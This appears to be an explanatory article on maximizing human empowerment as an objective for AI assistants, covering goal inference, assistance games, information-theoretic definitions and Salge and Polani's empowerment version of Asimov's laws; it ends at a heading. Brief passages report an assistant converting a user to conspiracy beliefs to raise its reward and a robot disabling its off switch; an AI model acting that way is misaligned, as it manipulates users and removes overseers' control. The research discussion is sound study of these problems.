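# Maximizing human empowerment as an AI objective

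## Why an AI might widen people's options instead of guessing their goals

In AI research, human empowerment is the degree to which a person's own actions can determine what happens next. Some researchers propose that a robot or software assistant should maximize this instead of working out what the person wants and helping them get it. The measure comes from information theory and dates from 2005. Researchers later began using it as an objective for machines that help people, in response to the weaknesses of guessing people's goals.

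*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot helping a person get past heavy objects in a hallway without knowing where they are headed. The robot could guess the destination from which way the person leans, then clear only that route or carry them there. It could instead move the objects aside and let the person walk, which requires no guess. In a second version, the robot controls four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses goals picks B, and the person stays stuck. A robot that estimates how much each door would expand where the person can go opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person cannot fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The person gets through without the robot guessing their destination.

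### How goal inference works

Researchers describe such situations with a few standard terms. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the person, the robot and the boxes are. An *action* is something an agent can do in that state, like pushing a box. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every state. For example, a commuter who takes the stairs whenever the lift has a queue is following a policy. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, such as 1 for reaching the kitchen and 0 for anything else.

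Goal inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward that would explain a person's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary planning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. The robot starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. After every action, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, three steps towards the kitchen make "kitchen" more likely and "front door" less likely. The robot gets those chances from a model of the person, which usually makes an action's probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how good the action is for the goal and β is how reliably the person picks good actions.

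*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in having a robot learn by watching and copying a person. First, a robot that learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, teaches the robot poorly. The paper instead proposes what researchers now call an assistance game, in which the person and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is.

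In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot starts with every preference equally likely and assumes the person made whatever they valued most, it learns from two staples only that staples are worth more. It then estimates a paperclip's value at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.90 to the person, while 50 of each would be worth 50. Making one of each loses the person 0.02 but gains them 4.10 if the robot responds by making 50 of each. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward teaching.

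For years researchers could solve these games only with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a helper for building houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible target houses. With a simulated player, the helper cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158 per house, while the finished share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. Real players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

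So goal inference can work at scale, and the case for empowerment cannot depend on denying that. But the Minecraft helper needed a model of how people behave and a predefined distribution of goals, and the target houses did not change during the build.

### Where the guess goes wrong

A robot that infers a person's goal by finding the best fit on a list of possibilities can keep careful track of its uncertainty and still have no way to detect that the right goal is missing from the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it passes too close to her. The robot's list of things she might care about includes distance to the table but not distance to her body. Her push also changes the arm's height, so the robot infers that she wants it nearer the table.

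Their fix compares her push with the least effort that would have produced the same change in height. If she pushed much harder than that, or mostly sideways, she probably meant something else, and the robot barely learns from the push. Recordings of 12 people correcting a real arm supported this idea. Corrections about something the robot knew of scored reliably higher on this test than corrections about something it didn't. The test keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn what she meant.

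Even a longer list can't cover every dish, since the same ingredients can make countless ones. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) drop the fixed list in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their kitchen robot uses a language model to propose dishes as the cooking goes on, and it asks a question ("Do you want red or white sauce?") when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. This seems a good approach when people can state their goal and don't mind being asked. *MindZero* (2026) notes that help is of limited use if it comes late, so waiting for better evidence has a drawback too, but early help towards the wrong goal can carry large penalties.

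People also make mistakes, and their behaviour alone does not show which actions are mistakes. Someone who always takes the long road home may like the view or may not know about the short cut. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this problem. It models a person as a reward R and a planner p, the mental process that turns R into behaviour. Any reward fits the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. If (p, R) fits, so does the opposite reward, −R, paired with a planner that reverses the reward before applying p. This second model describes someone who hates everything they do but always fails to avoid it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. The robot therefore needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, which it cannot learn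 by watching them.

How much this hurts in practice is less clear. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but the proof places the error on exactly the actions that the robot happens to see. Under a condition that many natural biases satisfied in the paper's experiments, the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people give better guesses. A crude model can still mislead in ordinary cases. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look enough steps ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes the person is nearly rational infers that the small reward is worth almost as much to them as the large one.

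A robot can misjudge a person's goal even when the person acts without mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person is building either an L or another shape, starting from two stacked blocks. Someone who wants the L can sensibly add the next block on top or at the side, while someone who wants the other shape can only add it at the side. When the robot sees a block go to the side, the evidence favours the other shape by only two to one. If the robot initially gave that shape probability b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, and the robot finishes the L whatever the person does next.

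In their fix, the robot still infers the person's goal, but it assumes that people choose moves partly to be understood, so it reads the side block as a signal. In tasks where one move can distinguish the goals, the person can then steer the robot to any of them, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the result corrigible, meaning that people can correct the machine, and also "maximally empowering", so goal inference and empowerment are closer here than they sound.

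People's goals also change, but the original assistance game treats the person's reward as "static". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, and it is unclear which request it should obey. The assistant may also be able to change what people want. In another of the paper's examples, being shown conspiracy theories is worth −100 to Bob by his present values, but once he believes them, each further showing is worth +100 to him. Over three steps or more, an assistant that maximizes Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment will convert him. The paper compares eight definitions of serving a person whose goals change, and finds that each either risks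 this kind of influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Language models have trouble even when users announce the change. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, rewrote standard test problems as conversations in which a simulated user reveals details late, revises them and switches tasks. After six such turns, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The losses were uneven, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% on a software test, so training may remove this weakness. The problem has had less attention in robotics, where *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) still lists goal changes during a task as future work.

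*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether a person has a reward function at all. Assistance games allow for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but they assume there is one. If some of a person's values have no common scale, the reward function the robot is trying to learn does not exist.

### Leaving the choice to the person

A robot that clears every path avoids many of these problems. It has no list of goals from which the right one could be missing, and it doesn't have to decide whether a detour was a mistake. If the person changes their mind in the hallway, they can walk the other way, and the robot has nothing to revise. But guessing gets people there faster when the list of goals is short and correct.

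The larger hope is that people will keep choosing for themselves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter rather than prescribing the best outcome. Christoph Salge, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, recalls an Isaac Asimov story in which robots end up putting all the humans in safe containers. The containers would keep people alive but leave them few options, so a robot designed to increase human empowerment would have a reason to let them out.

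The aim of keeping people's options open appeared in print a year before the empowerment measure did. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, lists "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny" among its motivations. It also proposes that the AI "leave options open, waiting for our decision" where humanity's course is still unsettled. But its method is to infer the goals of humanity as a whole, by extrapolating what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

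*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports large-scale evidence that conversations with today's AI assistants can disempower users, and warns that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage this. Its definition of empowerment is richer than the one that follows, because it includes a person's clarity and capacity to act on their own values.

### Counting control in bits

To maximize control, a machine needs a way to measure it. The measure is built from *entropy*, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among four equally likely doors has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits because it is easier to predict than a fair one. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each.

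*Mutual information* is how much of that uncertainty goes away when one learns something else. For a person's action A and a later state S, it is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), the entropy of the state minus the average entropy that remains once the action is known. For example, suppose a person in a dark room presses the light switch half the time, at random.

| Switch | Entropy of the lamp | Entropy left once the action is known | Mutual information |
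| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Works half the time | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Disconnected, lamp stays dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnected, lamp flickers at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

A switch that works half the time gives the person less than a third of the control that a reliable one does. The flickering lamp leaves the future as open as it could be, but the person can't influence it. Empowerment therefore requires the person's own actions to affect which of the possible futures occurs. The figures also depend on how the person behaves. Someone who never touches a working switch scores zero, which is one reason researchers use more than one definition of empowerment.

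The table depends on how likely a press is to light the lamp, not on whether the person likes the light on. A *world model* supplies such probabilities by predicting which state will follow an action, without scoring the result. An assistant that maximizes human empowerment therefore needs a model of what people's actions bring about, but doesn't need a model of what people want.

Whether it would be good to build such an assistant depends on three questions. Would it leave people in control, including of the assistant itself? Could it raise its measure of empowerment without giving anyone real control, perhaps because its world model is wrong or because it counts trivial differences as different futures? And what should it do when keeping a person's options wide conflicts with what they want, as when Alice asked it to take away some of hers?

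## How empowerment is defined and computed

Mutual information is zero for someone who never touches a working lamp switch, although they could light the lamp at any moment. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted to measure what an agent could do, so they took the best case. An agent's empowerment in a state s is

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ),

where the maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions. The number n is the *horizon*, or how many steps ahead one looks. A₁, …, Aₙ are the actions along the way and Sₙ is the state at the end. A "way of choosing" gives a probability to each possible sequence of actions.

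Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a communication channel. For a noisy telephone line, it is the most information that can get through per use with the best choice of signals. Here the actions are the signal, the world is the line and the later state is what arrives, hence the name channel-capacity empowerment. Nobody has to choose actions with the probabilities that achieve the maximum. As Du and colleagues note, those probabilities are used only to calculate it.

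### Some worked cases

If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, and the sequences lead to k different results in total, empowerment is log₂ k bits. This maximum is reached by choosing actions so that all k results are equally likely. Four results give 2 bits and eight give 3. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from one possible result to two counts as much as going from 50 to 100. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore gains most by helping people who can reach very few different results.

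Two actions with the same result count as one option, like doors C and D in the earlier example, so a choice between them is worth zero bits.

Unreliable actions give a person less empowerment. Suppose one button opens a door and another shuts it, but each fails 10% of the time by doing the other's job. Pressing each button half the time makes both outcomes equally likely, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing which button was pressed still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Subtracting this from 1 bit gives an empowerment of 0.53 bits, so a 10% failure rate reduces the person's empowerment by almost half.

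*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, applies the measure to a maze of ten by ten squares. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, which makes 3,125 possible sequences over five steps. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, report that empowerment in the maze ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means the agent can reach 11 squares from the most cramped position and 46 from the most open one.

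### Actions fixed in advance

In the original definition, the agent picks its whole sequence of actions at the start and can't adjust it in response to what it observes. This can understate what people can do. Suppose a light flashes red or green at random and then goes out. After red, the left button opens a door and the right one shuts it. After green, they do the reverse. A person who must choose a button before the flash will find the door open half the time whichever they choose, so their empowerment is zero bits. If they can see the light first, they can choose whether the door ends up open or shut, so their empowerment is 1 bit.

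*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces a version of empowerment with feedback to work by Capdepuy in 2011. This version replaces mutual information with *directed information*, which sums over time steps how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations revealed. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most situations and to require much more computation. But people do adjust their actions to what they observe, so Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig use the feedback version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). Its value is never lower than that of the version without feedback, because a person can always ignore the feedback.

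The channel also includes the assistant's behaviour. If an assistant reopens the door every time the person shuts it, the open and close buttons both lead to an open door, and the person has zero bits of empowerment even though the buttons work. A person's empowerment therefore depends on what the assistant will do.

### What people could do and what they actually do

Effective empowerment is the same mutual information, calculated with the probabilities with which the person actually acts instead of the ones that maximize it. Suppose someone has two perfectly reliable buttons and presses one of them 90% of the time. Their capacity is 1 bit, but the outcome is fairly predictable, so their effective empowerment, which equals the outcome's entropy, is 0.47 bits.

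Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use a hiker to illustrate the difference between capacity and effective empowerment. Staying on the peak, where many trails begin, keeps capacity high, while walking down a different trail on different days produces effective empowerment. They credit the distinction to Capdepuy, who wrote of "potential" and "actualized" empowerment, and warn that modern papers do not always keep the two apart. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the version that depends on behaviour "on-policy empowerment".

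Effective empowerment can never exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over possible behaviours, including the person's real one. It can be far lower than capacity for someone who is doing well. A person who wants the door open and always presses "open" gets what they want, but their effective empowerment is zero because their action never varies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal is the opposite of maximizing this kind of information, because maximizing it requires some randomness.

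The gap between capacity and the information a person's behaviour generates shrinks if their goals vary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. They then simulated a person who wants one of the five outcomes, picked at random, and always takes the action most likely to produce it. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and the person's behaviour generated 0.497 bits, or 85% of capacity. An assistant may therefore get a fair picture of someone's options by watching them pursue many different goals, though it may learn almost nothing about those options if they pursue only one.

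An assistant that maximizes the effective version could raise the score of the person with two buttons from 0.47 to 1 bit by getting them to press each button half the time, even though this gives them no new option.

Researchers accept this drawback because effective empowerment is much easier to estimate. An assistant can learn it from records of what the person did and what followed, whereas capacity also depends on things the person has never tried. The formula varies between papers, so their numbers are rarely comparable. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time. That time is chosen with a fixed chance of stopping at each step, so near futures count more than distant ones. The assistant maximizes the sum of these values over the whole interaction. *When Assisting One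 Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a sequence of actions and the state at the end of it.

### Control is more than access

Research on *side effects*, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room, has produced two related measures. Designers subtract both as penalties from the robot's task reward, and both concern what the robot itself can still bring about.

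*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, γ is a discount of at most 1, and the maximum runs over policies. If γ is 1, reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever getting to y. *Relative reachability* compares the robot's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, so the robot gets a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

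*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with a set of extra reward functions. For each function, the robot estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward alone. The penalty for the action is Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, where ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that disables its off switch gains ability. The extra rewards don't need to resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent side effects.

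Empowerment differs from both because it depends on whose actions make the difference. Suppose a person has a button that opens or shuts a door, as they choose, each minute. Then someone disconnects the button, and a stranger opens or shuts the door each minute by tossing a coin. With γ = 1, the reachability of "door open" is 1 before and after, since the door will open sooner or later. With γ = 0.9, it falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, because of the occasional wait. But the person's empowerment over the door falls from 1 bit to zero. (If they can walk through whenever the door happens to be open, they keep some control over where they are.)

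Attainable utility would reflect part of this loss, because the person could now obtain a reward for keeping the door open only half the time. But if the stranger held the door open, that reward would be as attainable as before, even though the person would still have no control over the door. Yang and colleagues similarly note that an assistant can weaken someone's influence while every state stays reachable, because others now provide the access.

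Empowerment depends on how many outcomes a person controls, not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks. One set of possible futures has replaced another, so empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty for reducing empowerment would not register the broken vase. Relative reachability would register it because it compares the futures one by one. An assistant could likewise replace the options a person cares about with an equal number that they don't care about, without changing the empowerment score.

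### Choices that change the number

The formula doesn't fix the horizon. With a horizon of one step, the maze agent's empowerment depends only on the walls next to it, and a tiny cell can score as high as an open field. With five steps, the more central squares score higher. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or about 6.6 bits, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this problem, which any all-powerful agent would face, the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods." An assistant that uses a short horizon neglects what a person could achieve with time. A long horizon can hide the difference between an easy life and a hard one if both eventually allow the same results.

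The modeller must also decide which states count as different. Take a thermostat that a person can set to any tenth of a degree from 15 to 25. Counting only whole degrees gives 11 states and 3.5 bits of empowerment, while counting tenths gives 101 states and 6.7 bits, though few people could feel a change of a tenth of a degree.

Klyubin and colleagues addressed this by measuring what reaches the agent's own senses rather than the state of the world. In their example, choosing which hand to turn a page with is worth 0 bits if only the visible page counts, but 1 bit if the feeling in each hand counts too. They also point out that a patient's ability to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives it, even if a neurosurgeon can see it happen.

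An agent's empowerment can depend on what it senses as well as what it can do. In the maze paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a box in an open grid world. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, every position has the same empowerment. If it can also sense the box, positions near the box score higher, although the agent has no more power over the world than before. If the box can't be moved, positions near it score lower because it blocks the way, whether or not the agent can sense it.

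*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that in deterministic worlds, an agent's empowerment over what it observes can't exceed its empowerment over the state itself. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) chooses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state count toward empowerment.

A further problem with human empowerment is that the machine measures it. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the person and the robot both see the full state. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means the person can get credit for effects they would never notice.

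Empowerment also depends on how the modeller describes actions, and Turner and colleagues object that it is too sensitive to this choice. Adding a second "open" button leaves capacity unchanged, because the maximum can be reached without the duplicate. But treating "cross the room" as one action instead of ten raises empowerment over one step, even though the room and the person stay the same.

Knowing more about their situation can also raise a person's empowerment. In the example of the flashing light, a person who knows the colour has 1 bit of empowerment and a person who doesn't has none. Salge and colleagues report a proof that average empowerment never falls when an agent knows more about its state, so a person could gain control from an explanation alone.

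### Computing capacity exactly

Empowerment can be computed just by counting the states within reach when the results of actions are certain. The standard method for uncertain results is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto discovered independently in 1972. It starts with a guess about how often to take each action and improves that guess step by step.

For the lamp switch that works half the time, the previous section found 0.31 bits for someone who presses it half the time, but this may not be the highest value they could achieve. The algorithm works as follows.

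1. Give both actions the same probability. The person presses 50% of the time, so the lamp lights 25% of the time.
2. For each action a, calculate how distinctive its results are, with d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. Here p(s|a) is the chance of a result after that action and p(s) is its overall chance. For pressing, this is ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) = 0.208. For leaving the switch alone, it is log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415.
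3. Average these values, weighting each by the probability of its action. This gives the mutual information for the current guess, 0.311 bits.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. The chance of pressing falls to 46.4%.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the numbers settle.

| Round | Chance of pressing | d(press) | d(leave alone) | Mutual information |
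| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 46.4% | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 44.1% | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 40.0% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Pressing less often helps because leaving the switch alone has a reliable result and pressing does not. At the limit, both actions are equally distinctive, so changing how often each is chosen cannot increase the mutual information further, and the capacity is 0.322 bits. At every round, the true capacity lies between the mutual information and the largest d, so the computation can stop once these two bounds are close enough. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used this kind of check in their 50,000 situations to keep the error below about a hundred-millionth of a bit.

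Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences over five steps, about 10 million over ten and about 95 trillion over twenty. The algorithm also needs the probability of every end state after every sequence, and nobody knows these probabilities for a real kitchen.

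### Estimating it in larger worlds

The simplest shortcut is to try only a sample of the possible action sequences. In their grid world with movable blocks, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. This estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and it tends to miss places that a person could reach on purpose but random moves rarely reach. For example, in an open maze, only one of the 3,125 five-step sequences leads five squares north, so 1,000 random samples would include it only about 27% of the time. Salge and colleagues describe a way to address this by keeping only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then building longer ones from their end points.

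Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn the calculation into a guessing game. They train a neural network to look at the starting state and the end state and guess which actions came between. If the network can tell what the agent did from the result, the actions must have made a difference. In symbols,

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A | S)],

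where q(A | S) is the probability the network gives to the actions that really occurred. The two sides are equal if the network's probabilities are exactly right. Take the two buttons that each fail 10% of the time. After seeing the door open, a perfect guesser is 90% confident that the person pressed "open", and the formula gives the correct 0.53 bits. A poorly trained guesser that is only 60% confident gives 0.20 bits.

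This method needs only examples of actions and their results, not a list of every possibility, so it can work directly from images. In worlds small enough for exact calculation, agents using the estimates behaved like agents using the exact values. Apart from sampling error, the estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. But an assistant compares situations, so an underestimate in one can be as misleading as an overestimate in the other. For example, if the network was trained on many examples from a kitchen but few from a workshop, the person may appear to have less control in the workshop only because the network's estimates are worse there.

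For smoothly moving systems such as robot arms, empowerment can be computed without a guessing network. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the usual approach, which approximates how small changes in the controls shift the final state and assumes bell-shaped distributions. The problem then splits into independent directions of movement, each of which contributes ½ log₂ (1 + signal/noise) bits, where signal is the variance produced by the controls and noise is the variance of the noise. For example, a direction with three times as much signal as noise contributes 1 bit. A rule called *water-filling* divides a limited amount of effort among the directions, giving more to those with less noise and none to those with too much. Without any noise, the capacity would be infinite, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds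 noise to the sensor, in an amount the modeller has to choose.

According to Du and colleagues, none of these methods was fast enough for an assistant that learns while a real person uses it, so in their user study they replaced empowerment with the spread of sampled end states. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment by training a network to match actions with the futures that followed them. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes capacity itself at scale in complex, continuous worlds. Assistants in such worlds therefore maximize either a rough substitute or effective empowerment, which depends on people's habits as well as their options.

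## From a robot's own empowerment to the human's: Salge and Polani's proposal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv intended empowerment as something for an agent to increase for itself when it had no other task. For each action it could take now, the agent works out which states might follow and computes the empowerment of each state. It then takes the action that leads to the highest average empowerment. It doesn't have to use the options it gains. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent at the top of a cliff. Being able to jump adds to its empowerment, but it doesn't jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. If its movements are unreliable, it also keeps back from the edge.

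This rule alone can balance a pendulum or keep a bicycle upright. It also leads a robot to avoid damage, because a destroyed robot has zero empowerment. But it gives the robot little reason to spend time with people. According to *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict, so it keeps its distance. Salge and Polani expect a robot that raises only its own empowerment to move away from people unless they can do something for it, such as repair it.

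### Putting the person into the formula

Salge and Polani keep the formula but apply it to the person's actions and senses instead of the robot's. The robot still chooses its own actions, but it scores them by how much the person's actions could affect what the person later perceives. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, Polani says the team wanted the robot to "see the world through the eyes of the human".

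The robot therefore has to distinguish the person from their surroundings and model what they can do, what they can perceive and what each of their actions would lead to. Mistakes here change whom the robot helps and how. If it assumes that everyone can climb stairs, it will treat the upper floor as reachable for someone in a wheelchair and see no benefit in calling the lift. Likewise, if it assumes that a person senses only their own position, it will protect their ability to move around but not their view from the window. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) applied the idea to simulated crowds in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describing each person's situation by who was nearby and how those neighbours were moving.

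### Asimov's laws without words

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Salge and Polani match each law to a quantity they can compute. The three quantities are the person's empowerment, the robot's empowerment, and *transfer empowerment*, which is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's senses.

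| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose senses | Law it stands in for | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human empowerment | Person's | Person's | First (safety) | Protects people and keeps out of their way |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's | Robot's | Second (obedience) | Stays where the person can affect it and responds reliably |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Third (self-preservation) | Avoids damage and getting stuck |

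Salge and Polani wanted to avoid language because robots in 2017 couldn't work out what a word like "harm" meant in a given situation. That argument is much weaker now. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws, in English, among its constitutions for robots, and *Emergent Alignment* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether answers comply with an expanded version of them. But Salge and Polani also argued that understanding language perfectly wouldn't settle what counts as harm, since fluent speakers still go to court over it. Their own method replaces this difficulty with another, because someone still has to decide which differences between futures count.

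Salge and Polani see the three quantities as secondary to whatever job the robot has. For example, a robot could use them to choose between two equally good ways of doing the job. They don't claim that the quantities amount to a complete ethics for robots.

### The simulated rooms

In their own simulations, Salge and Polani placed one person and one robot on a flat floor. They computed one of the quantities for every position the robot could take and drew the values as a map. A robot following the map would move towards higher values.

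One map shows how a person's empowerment depends on where the robot stands in a room with a laser. The laser stops the person but not the robot, whose body can block the beam. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in front of the laser, because the person can then walk past, but only if they are close enough to cross the beam within the horizon. Their empowerment is low when the robot is right beside them and in the way. A robot maximizing human empowerment would therefore clear a path for the person and avoid blocking them, without a rule for either behavior.

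To study the robot's own empowerment, Salge and Polani gave the robot a safety shutdown that turns it off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person. Inside that distance, its empowerment is zero. Just outside, its empowerment depends on where it expects the person to go. They compared two predictions of the person's next three steps, each based on 2,000 simulated paths. In the more accurate one, the person headed for the upper left of the room. With a prediction like this, the robot can keep more of its empowerment while staying close behind the person, so better knowledge of people makes it less likely to avoid them.

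On a map of human-to-robot transfer empowerment for the same room, the scores are slightly higher in a ring around the person, at the shutdown distance. There the person can stop the robot by stepping forward or leave it running by stepping back, so they have some control over where it ends up. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same area. Salge and Polani explain that only one agent can have full control of the robot's position, so the person gains control at the robot's expense. A robot that maximizes both quantities therefore has reasons both to approach the ring and to avoid it.

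In the last simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is now much higher wherever the robot has a clear view of the person and is too far away to be shut down. Salge and Polani built the copying in, so the map shows that transfer empowerment is higher where a person can steer the robot, but not that a robot would learn to copy anyone.

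### Obedience as a reliable response

Salge and Polani acknowledge that transfer empowerment rewards a robot for responding consistently to a person, not for following orders. Suppose a person points left or right and the robot rolls one way or the other. The person has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over the robot's position if it always goes where they point, and also if it always goes the opposite way. If it goes where they point 90% of the time, they have only 0.53 bits, so the contrary robot scores higher than the mostly obedient one. Salge and Polani respond that people can learn how a consistent robot reacts and use their movements as a simple command language. Learning this seems feasible if the robot has a few predictable reactions, but harder if it has thousands.

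A robot can also score well on human-to-robot transfer empowerment without responding to the person. If its camera shows the person waving, the person's actions have affected what it senses. Salge and Polani avoided this by letting the simulated robot sense only its own position. If the person and the robot could both sense everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be identical.

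Van der Heiden, van Hoof, Salge and colleagues (2022) closed this gap in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment*. They measured transfer empowerment, the influence of one agent's action on the other agent's next action, so watching no longer counts. Both agents were AI systems. A "speaker" that knew the target sent symbols to a "listener" that had to move there, and both received transfer empowerment as a bonus on top of the task reward.

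| Task | Average distance from target, without bonus | With bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple: one symbol per landmark | 0.221 | 0.414 |
| Challenging: more landmarks than symbols | 0.440 | 0.460 |
| Hard: obstacles, and landmarks the listener can't see | 0.520 | 0.440 |

In the hard task, the bonus also cut collisions by more than half. The speaker gained nearly perfect control over the listener's movements, and one symbol came to mean "wait", an action the listener never used without the bonus. But in the simple task, the bonus made the pair perform worse. So rewarding influence can produce a machine that responds reliably to signals, though the task reward made those responses useful, and no people took part.

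### Danger and overprotection

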